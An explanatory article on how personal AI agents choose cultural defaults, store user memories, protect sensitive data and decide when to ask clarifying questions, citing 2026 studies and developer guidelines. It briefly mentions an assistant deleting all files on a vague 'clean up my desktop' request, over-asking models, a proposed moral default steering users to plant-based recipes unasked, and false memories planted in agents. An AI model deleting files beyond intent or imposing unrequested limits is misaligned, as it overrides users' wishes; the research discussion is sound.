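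Agents didn't always behave suitably even when they had the right setting. Some users wanted the agent to ask about missing details, either all at once or one by one. Even when told this, agents tended to ask too little and guess. When agents chose the correct setting, they behaved suitably only 60% of the time for these two settings and three other difficult ones, such as keeping replies short, compared with 95% for the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's default habits can override a preference it has been given.

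The test provides little evidence about cultural differences, because all four users come from American television. Those differences could make the problem harder, since countries also differ in how formally people treat colleagues and friends.

### A custom that has to last twenty turns

An AI agent can stop applying something the user said earlier in the same conversation. A user planning to visit a Chinese friend might say at the start that the friend cares about traditional taboos, and fifteen messages later the agent might suggest a clock, a taboo gift. Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this cultural drift in *CulSTAR*. They wrote 500 scenarios set in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, each with a simulated user, and ran them in English and in a local language for up to 20 turns. At every turn where a cultural requirement applied, a model judge checked whether the reply respected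 it.

Three small models followed the requirements 51% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and language. The models followed only 14% to 31% of the requirements in all of the first five turns where each requirement applied.

Zheng and colleagues gave the models a memory that separates confirmed facts about the user from guesses and assigns each guess a confidence level. They also trained the models to update the memory and check their own replies. The models then met the requirements 71% to 80% of the time, and 36% to 53% of the requirements survived five turns.

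The researchers tested the parts separately only in Llama 3.1. In that model, the memory and a brief round of training to use it accounted for most of the improvement in survival, but they didn't reliably stop the model from contradicting a requirement outright. In the local languages, contradictions rose from 10.3% to 12.0% of the turns where a requirement applied, and fell to 7.5% only after the further training. The full system takes about 1.8 times as long to run. It is not known whether it would help larger models, which may drift less to begin with.

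### New users, and users who change

An agent has nothing to remember about a new user, so it relies on its prior or on cues in the conversation. In the invented example of two countries, an agent that always tries to book an early table first suits most users in country A but few in country B. Even if its memory then worked perfectly, so that nobody had to correct the time twice, most users in B would still have to correct it once, and do the same for tipping, tone and every other detail on which the agent's defaults suit A.

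A long history doesn't help if it doesn't cover the request. If someone has used an agent only for spreadsheets, the agent has no relevant history when they ask for a restaurant. A developer can fill the gap with patterns from other users, but then it matters as much as before which users those are.

The agent's own guesses can also end up in the memory. If the agent books dinner for 7 p.m. and Inés puts up with it, the memory may record that she dines at seven. After three such dinners, the record seems to show a firm habit, though it began as the model's default. To avoid this, the memory would have to include who chose the time. An evidence field like the one in *HabitusMem* could hold that information.

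Remembered habits can mislead an agent after the user moves. Inés's calendar shows five dinners at 9:30 in Madrid and two at 7:30 since she moved to Oslo. An agent that uses her most common dinner time will keep looking for tables at 9:30, when some kitchens in Oslo may have closed. One that uses her most recent dinner time will book 7:30 on her next visit to Madrid. It would be better to remember that she eats at 9:30 in Madrid and 7:30 in Oslo, but the agent can only do this if it records where each dinner took place.

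In small tests with ten questions of each type, Lu and colleagues found that agents answered nine out of ten correctly when a new preference replaced an old one. When a user asked the assistant to forget a preference, one agent answered only one question correctly and the other answered two, even though the memory marked the preference as withdrawn every time. If Inés tells her agent to forget that she likes tapas, it may record her request and still suggest tapas.

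### When the dinner or the gift is for someone else

Even an agent that remembers its user perfectly can choose the wrong default when the result is for someone else. If a Chinese user's agent has learned to give even sums at weddings, it will wrongly give an even sum at a Japanese wedding. Inés's agent may have learned from her Spanish friends that a guest who declines is busy. It would then drop Maryam, who expects a second invitation.

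The invitation involves both kinds of preference. Inés can decide how warm it sounds, but it should address her oldest guest the way that guest expects. The hour has to suit everyone attending.

Gifts can also mislead a system about what the user likes. If Inés buys jasmine tea for her sister, a system that doesn't separate gifts from other purchases may record that Inés likes jasmine tea. Lu and colleagues tested this with ten such purchases. Their system correctly recorded all ten as gifts, but the agents still recommended the same item to the user afterwards in nearly every case. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the user had also mentioned liking the item.

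*What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) proposes strict rules for such cases. Each stored event records the person it concerns, the task, and whether it was a one-off choice or an explicit preference. The agent may never use an event about one person to make a recommendation for another. Under these rules, it wouldn't add the sister's tea to Inés's own shopping or use Inés's tastes to choose presents for her sister. If it had no notes about a recipient, it would have to look up the local custom or ask Inés.

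If the agent keeps notes on recipients, it builds up a file on people who never agreed to one, such as Yusuf, who told Inés about his fast but didn't share it with her software.

### What the store reveals

Religion and origin are useful for filling in defaults, but they are also among the most sensitive facts a company can hold. European data protection law gives extra protection to "special-category" data, which includes religion, ethnic origin and health. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about real users. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the audit covered 2,050 entries donated by 80 people. Special-category data appeared in 7% of the entries, but 54% of the participants had at least one such entry. GPT-4o labelled the entries, so these percentages are approximate.

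OpenAI's documentation indicates that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks it to. The audit concludes that the stored entries contradict this, though the percentages alone don't show how many users had asked ChatGPT to remember such information.

An agent could store less by recording the default without the reason for it. "No pork when Yusuf comes" is enough to choose a restaurant, and it gives the agent no reason to guess what else a Muslim guest might want. But the note doesn't mention alcohol, so the agent might still pick a wine bar. Even without the reason, an agent or an intruder could combine the note with the record of the lunch that was moved during Ramadan and infer Yusuf's religion. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* describes this risk, in which a sensitive fact appears in no single record but can be inferred when the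 system retrieves several together.

Privacy also makes it harder to find out whether memory helps real people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies that used their memories in different ways and chose the one they would rather receive. This is a more direct test than asking a language model to play the user. The researchers removed identifying details about the participants and anyone they mentioned, but warn that this doesn't make personal stories anonymous. A similar study of cultural defaults would need people from several countries to share months of records of their dinners, messages and gifts.

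## When should an agent ask, and what should it do when it cannot?

If an agent has no cue or stored note about when Inés eats, it can ask her, which takes her perhaps half a minute. But her dinner request leaves out eight details, and answering a question about each would take her about four minutes. She could have booked the table herself in that time. The agent therefore has to choose which questions are worth asking and settle the other details another way.

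### Weighing the question against the mistake

An agent should ask when the expected benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking. If the answer would prevent a mistake, this benefit is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong multiplied by the harm the mistake would cause.

In the invented example of two countries, an agent that knew each user's country still booked the wrong time for 25% of users. Suppose fixing a wrong booking takes the user 40 minutes of phone calls and apologies, while converting a temperature from the wrong unit takes 12 seconds.

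| | Wrong dinner hour | Wrong temperature unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 25% | 25% |
| Cost of a mistake | 40 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Expected cost of guessing | 10 minutes | 0.05 minutes |
| Cost of a question | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Better response | Ask | State the assumption |

Asking about the hour is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.5/40, or 1.25%. Asking about the unit is never worthwhile, because it takes longer than fixing the mistake. If the agent writes "21 °C" instead of "21", the user can see which unit it assumed.

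This rule is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of a question q as:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent believes about the user's wishes, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. Each possible answer y has probability p(y) and would change the beliefs to b_y. The agent asks the most valuable question if it is worth more than the trouble of asking it, updates its beliefs, and repeats until no question is worth asking. For the dinner hour, V(b) is −10 minutes and V(b_y) is 0 after any answer, so the question is worth 10 minutes. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, if the restaurant has only one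 table left, the agent gains nothing by asking whether Inés prefers 9 or 9:30.

The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on distinguishing real changes of preference from false memories planted in an agent, proves a version for unreliable answers. In terms of time, the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the chance that the answer is wrong plus the time the question takes as a fraction of the time a mistake would waste. Half a minute is 1.25% of 40 minutes, so if Inés answers wrongly 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 6.25%, still well below 25%.

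The agent could also tell Inés that it will book 7 p.m. unless she objects. Suppose she needs six seconds to read this and half a minute to correct it. If she catches a wrong time in 90% of cases, the expected time lost is 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40), or about 1.2 minutes, so asking is still better. Stating the assumption is better only if she catches more than about 97% of wrong times, which is a lot to expect of someone who habitually presses "approve".

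Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using a model to estimate the probabilities. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one game, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the penalty was 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by never asking. The model presumably overestimated how informative the answers would be.

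With cultural details, an agent is more likely to ask too little than too much, because the rule works only if the agent knows that people differ. If it takes an early dinner for granted and puts its chance of error at 1%, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.4 minutes from guessing and skip the half-minute question.

### Searching or working while waiting

The user isn't always free to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. After submitting a question, an agent can keep searching the user's records or do the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

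Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Inés's records show her usual dinner hour, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. After a few failures, the agent should stop searching and ask.

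An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while the user answers. For Inés's dinner, it could ask about the hour first, then check which restaurants can serve Yusuf while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang also show that an agent can't set its question's priority from its own task alone, because each question the person answers delays the others. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, a policy that took these delays into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that agents know the relevant probabilities, which they rarely would for a new user.

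### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask, which requires a way to score its questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) introduced a method called CIGAsk and tested it on three sets of questions about financial tables, text passages and general knowledge. In one example, someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019.

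During training, the model earns points for a correct final answer, for asking at the right time, and for asking a useful clarifying question. It gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't or if it asks about a clear one. To score the usefulness of a clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the model earns 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33 points. "Which period are you asking about?" earns a reward for usefulness, but "Could you provide more context?" earns little, because the user just repeats the original question.

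The table shows results on the financial questions for a model with 7 billion parameters. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Training on sample conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
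| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for usefulness | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |

With only a prompt, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. CIGAsk reversed this, but the trained model still asked too often. Only about 16% of the questions in this set are ambiguous, so out of every 100, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. About six in ten of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

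Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that use tools. They trained a small separate model to watch an agent handle requests from a simulated customer at an online shop and ask the customer a question when the agent seemed to lack information. A question earned points if the reply raised the model's estimate of the probability of the customer's true goal, and staying silent earned zero. The customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn points by asking vague ones.

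Averaged over five agents, the trained model raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model asked 2.6 and left the success rate slightly lower, at 23.0%. The trained model's largest gain was 5.4 percentage points, on airline tasks, which weren't part of its training. But there were only 50 of these tasks, so the gain amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent. When Deng and colleagues forced the model to ask, the success rate rose until it was asking a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

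Missing information wasn't the main reason for failure. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with them, and 18.0% when it received the customer's full wishes from the start.

Both methods used simulated users who knew exactly what they wanted, and both need training data that shows what was missing from each request. CIGAsk depends on annotators to label each question as ambiguous or clear, and Li, Wu and Meng warn that the resulting model may treat groups of users unevenly if the groups phrase things differently. The labels could also pass on the annotators' defaults. If the annotators all eat at seven, they may label "Book dinner for four on Friday" as clear, and the training would penalise the model for asking Inés what time she wants.

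### Asking real people what they want

One of the earlier studies, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), did use real people. GPT-4 interviewed some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

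The interviews produced better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. Participants also found answering them less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. With 20 to 30 people per group, the study couldn't detect small differences, and GPT-4 is now many generations old. But the result suggests that an agent shouldn't expect users to write a complete list of their preferences in advance.

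Most of the follow-up papers used models in place of people. *STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model on its own simulated interviews, keeping only those that led to good answers. *TO-GATE* (2025) added a penalty for ineffective questions and a component that summarises the user's replies, using conversations generated by GPT-4. *TO-GATE* acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could be different.

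In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Americans discussed their own health questions with two assistants in random order, one of which actively asked for context. They rated both on qualities such as helpfulness and ease of use. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Is That Clear?* and report that studies of this kind often find that people prefer the questioning assistant's answers.

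### People check less after answering

The same paper by Zheng and colleagues reports an experiment that shows a drawback of asking. The 180 participants faced everyday decisions, such as arranging a dinner for friends in Chicago or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant then presented a plan, and two of every three plans broke a requirement the participant had been given. For instance, someone who needed a lock within a week and chose to install it themselves might get a plan that included self-installation but had a two-week delivery.

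| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They were also more likely to accept a flawed plan when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Questions about installation seem to have reassured them about everything related to it, including the delivery date.

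Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant followed the preferences it had asked about, while people who weren't asked got a random choice and had more reason to request changes. But this doesn't explain why people overlooked more flaws in the parts they had answered questions about. When the agent is likely to make other mistakes, the decision rule should therefore include the risk that asking a question makes the user less likely to notice them. An agent that asks Inés about the hour should repeat the guest count, the price and the date before it books, because she may now be less likely to check them herself.

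### What users can't or won't say

People also put less effort into answering as the questions add up. In a web survey experiment by Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009), people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly than earlier ones. Their questionnaires were much longer than anything an agent should send, but the same tendency would make the eighth question about a dinner less useful than the first. It would also be more disruptive if it came at a bad moment, since research cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* shows that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work.

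Users can also be wrong about their own preferences. One participant in the study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written preferences than with no information, although the difference could be due to chance. People may find it easier to react to a concrete proposal than to describe what they want. Inés might not be able to say what she means by "not too expensive", but she can easily reject a menu at €70 a head.

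Other users don't know there is anything to decide. A Japanese visitor to New York may not think to set aside money for a tip, and Inés may not know that kitchens in Oslo close earlier than in Madrid. If the agent asks her what time she wants to eat, she will probably say 9:30, when the kitchen is no longer taking orders. A better question includes the missing fact: "The kitchen takes last orders at 9. Is 8:15 all right?"

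Some questions are intrusive. To choose a restaurant, the agent needs to know what the guests can't eat, not which religion they follow. It can ask, "Is there anything your guests don't eat?" and let Inés decide whether to mention Yusuf's faith.

An agent must notice that a detail is missing before it can decide whether to ask about it. Agents seldom ask about a restriction when the request looks complete without it, so a developer may need to give them a checklist. For a restaurant booking, the checklist might include the time, diet and budget, and the agent would have to mark each item as stated by the user, found in the records, or assumed.

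### Do some cultures welcome questions less?

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues included only people whose first language was English, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues recruited English speakers. The most relevant evidence on cultural differences is therefore indirect and comes from research on hospitality and choice.

In a 1991 article, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama contrast two hosts making a sandwich for a friend. The American host lists the fillings and asks which one the friend wants. The Japanese host remembers that the friend prefers turkey to beef and serves a turkey sandwich without asking. Asking shows respect for the American guest's right to choose, but it might suggest to the Japanese guest that the host hadn't been paying attention. The example illustrates a cultural difference without measuring it, so it doesn't show that Japanese users want an agent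 to guess.

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Anglo-American children solved the most puzzles when they chose the category themselves. Asian American children solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen it, and the fewest when the experimenter, a stranger, had chosen. If this applies to adults and software at all, it suggests that people may welcome someone else's choice when they trust that person to know them. A new agent hasn't earned that trust, so it has little reason to ask Asian users fewer questions. It could instead learn from each user's responses, and ask less if they keep answering "you decide".

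### Most people keep what is already chosen

An agent can't always get an answer. Inés may be on a plane, or the restaurant may hold the last table for only five minutes. Research on preset options suggests that Inés is likely to keep whatever the agent chooses in these cases.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. When donation was the default, 82% kept it, but when refusal was the default, only 42% switched to donating. The refusal default therefore changed the outcome for many people who would otherwise have agreed.

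Presets also affect meals and tips. At three Danish conferences, Pelle Guldborg Hansen and colleagues (2021) changed the lunch form so that the vegetarian meal was standard and guests could request meat. The share of guests who had the vegetarian meal rose from 2–13% to 86–89%. Kareem Haggag and Giovanni Paci (2014) studied over 13 million New York taxi rides and found that when the payment screen suggested higher amounts, passengers tipped more, but more of them left no tip. A preset that people find unreasonable can therefore backfire.

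The effect isn't always this strong. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found a sizeable average effect, but it varied widely, and a few studies found none. Presets worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

In these studies, people could usually see the preset value on a form. If an agent fills in the form and doesn't mention the value, the user has less opportunity to change it.

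### Five ways to choose without an answer

Several rules could determine the value an agent falls back on when it can't ask. Each suits some details better than others.

| Fallback rule | Best case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the local majority | A meal time in a town where most people eat at about the same hour | The same minority gets the wrong result every time |
| Use an international standard | Dates and measurements that cross borders | Most everyday habits have no standard |
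| Make the choice that is easiest to undo | A table with free cancellation | It helps only if someone notices the mistake in time |
| Exclude the fewest people | A group meal when the guests' diets are unknown | An option everyone can accept may be one nobody wanted |
| Use moral caution | A recipe for someone with no strong preference | The user didn't ask for a moral judgement |

**Following the local majority** produces the fewest wrong guesses if the agent knows nothing else about the user. In the invented country A, an early table suits 70% of users. But the other 30% have to correct the agent at every dinner, and they may well be the same people who have to correct it about food and holidays, such as immigrants or members of a religious minority. The agent also has to choose which majority to follow. It should use the norm where the restaurant is for kitchen hours, but the norm where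 the guests grew up may be a better guide to their tastes.

When an agent cannot ask, it can sometimes use an international standard. The date 4/12 means 4 December in London and April 12 in Chicago. The standard form, 2026-12-04, removes the ambiguity but looks odd in a dinner invitation. "Friday 4 December" is just as clear, and anyone can read it. No international standard covers who pays or how to address an older guest. Even where a standard exists, it may not suit the user. Most of the world uses Celsius, but an American who asks how hot to set the oven needs Fahrenheit.

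**Making the choice that is easiest to undo** limits the harm from a mistake without making the mistake less likely. If free cancellation cuts the time lost to a wrong booking from 40 minutes to two, the expected loss from guessing falls from 10 minutes to half a minute, no more than the time lost by asking. The agent can therefore hold a table now, save the invitation as a draft, and wait for Inés before sending it. The rule can also help with manners. In Spanish, *usted* is often the easier choice to undo, because people often start with it and later agree to use *tú*, while going back to *usted* can sound like a rebuke. But the formal version may hurt a close friend before anyone corrects it, and refundable hotel rooms usually cost more.

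An agent that doesn't know the guests should choose the restaurant likely to exclude the fewest people, one with a broad menu that includes vegetarian dishes and dishes without pork. Picking the strictest diet doesn't work, because restrictions can conflict. A vegan restaurant would suit a vegetarian and probably Yusuf, but if its kitchen relies on cashews and almonds, it could be dangerous for Tom's guest with a nut allergy. The agent should give more weight to avoiding an allergic reaction than to avoiding a disappointing meal. If nobody in Inés's family has a restriction, insisting on a broad menu would deprive them of the roast lamb they were looking forward to.

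Under the **moral caution** rule, the agent chooses the option least likely to do serious moral harm. The best-known example is the proposal that AI assistants should suggest plant-based recipes unless the user asks for meat. Advocates argue that no default is neutral, since suggesting chicken also steers people towards a choice. Farms hold more than 20 billion land animals at any one time, often in poor conditions, and livestock add substantially to greenhouse gas emissions. Advocates argue that if there is a reasonable chance that this is a grave wrong, an assistant should avoid contributing to it when the user would lose little. They say it should also explain the default and make it easy to switch.

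The main objection is that such a default is paternalistic. A user who asks for a quick dinner idea wants help with dinner, and the Danish lunches suggest that the default could change what many people eat without their thinking about it. Some advocates agree that it is paternalistic but reply that existing defaults steer people just as much, without a moral reason for doing so.

That reply doesn't settle whose morals an agent should follow. In a survey of American professors by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), about 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, but only about 19% of professors outside philosophy did. An agent that followed the ethicists would adopt the majority view of a small profession in one country. People from other traditions would be cautious about alcohol, beef or cooking on the Sabbath, and an agent that followed them all would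 leave users very few choices.

The proposal is easiest to defend when an agent suggests a recipe, because the user sees the suggestion before buying anything and can ask for another. It is much harder to defend when an agent orders the groceries without mentioning the substitution. For Inés's dinner, the agent may not need the moral argument, since including plant-based dishes is a good way to accommodate guests whose diets it doesn't know.

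### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses in training, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to read it "neither too literally nor too liberally". It also covers "background desiderata", which are standards a reply should meet even though the user might not think to mention them. Its example is a programmer who expects Claude to keep to the programming language already in use.

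Under its constitution, Claude should avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It can do this by stating its assumption and picking the option that is easiest to undo.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from the February 2025 version, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, which is the decision rule in words. It should normally make an attempt and say what it assumed, unless a mistake would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the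 example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 but mention no change to the guidance on asking.

Both documents rely on the model to recognise when a request is unclear. "Book dinner" most plausibly means a table at 9:30 for Inés and 6:30 for Tom. A model that assumes every user is like Tom can follow either company's guidance carefully and still book the early table for Inés, because it finds nothing ambiguous in her request.
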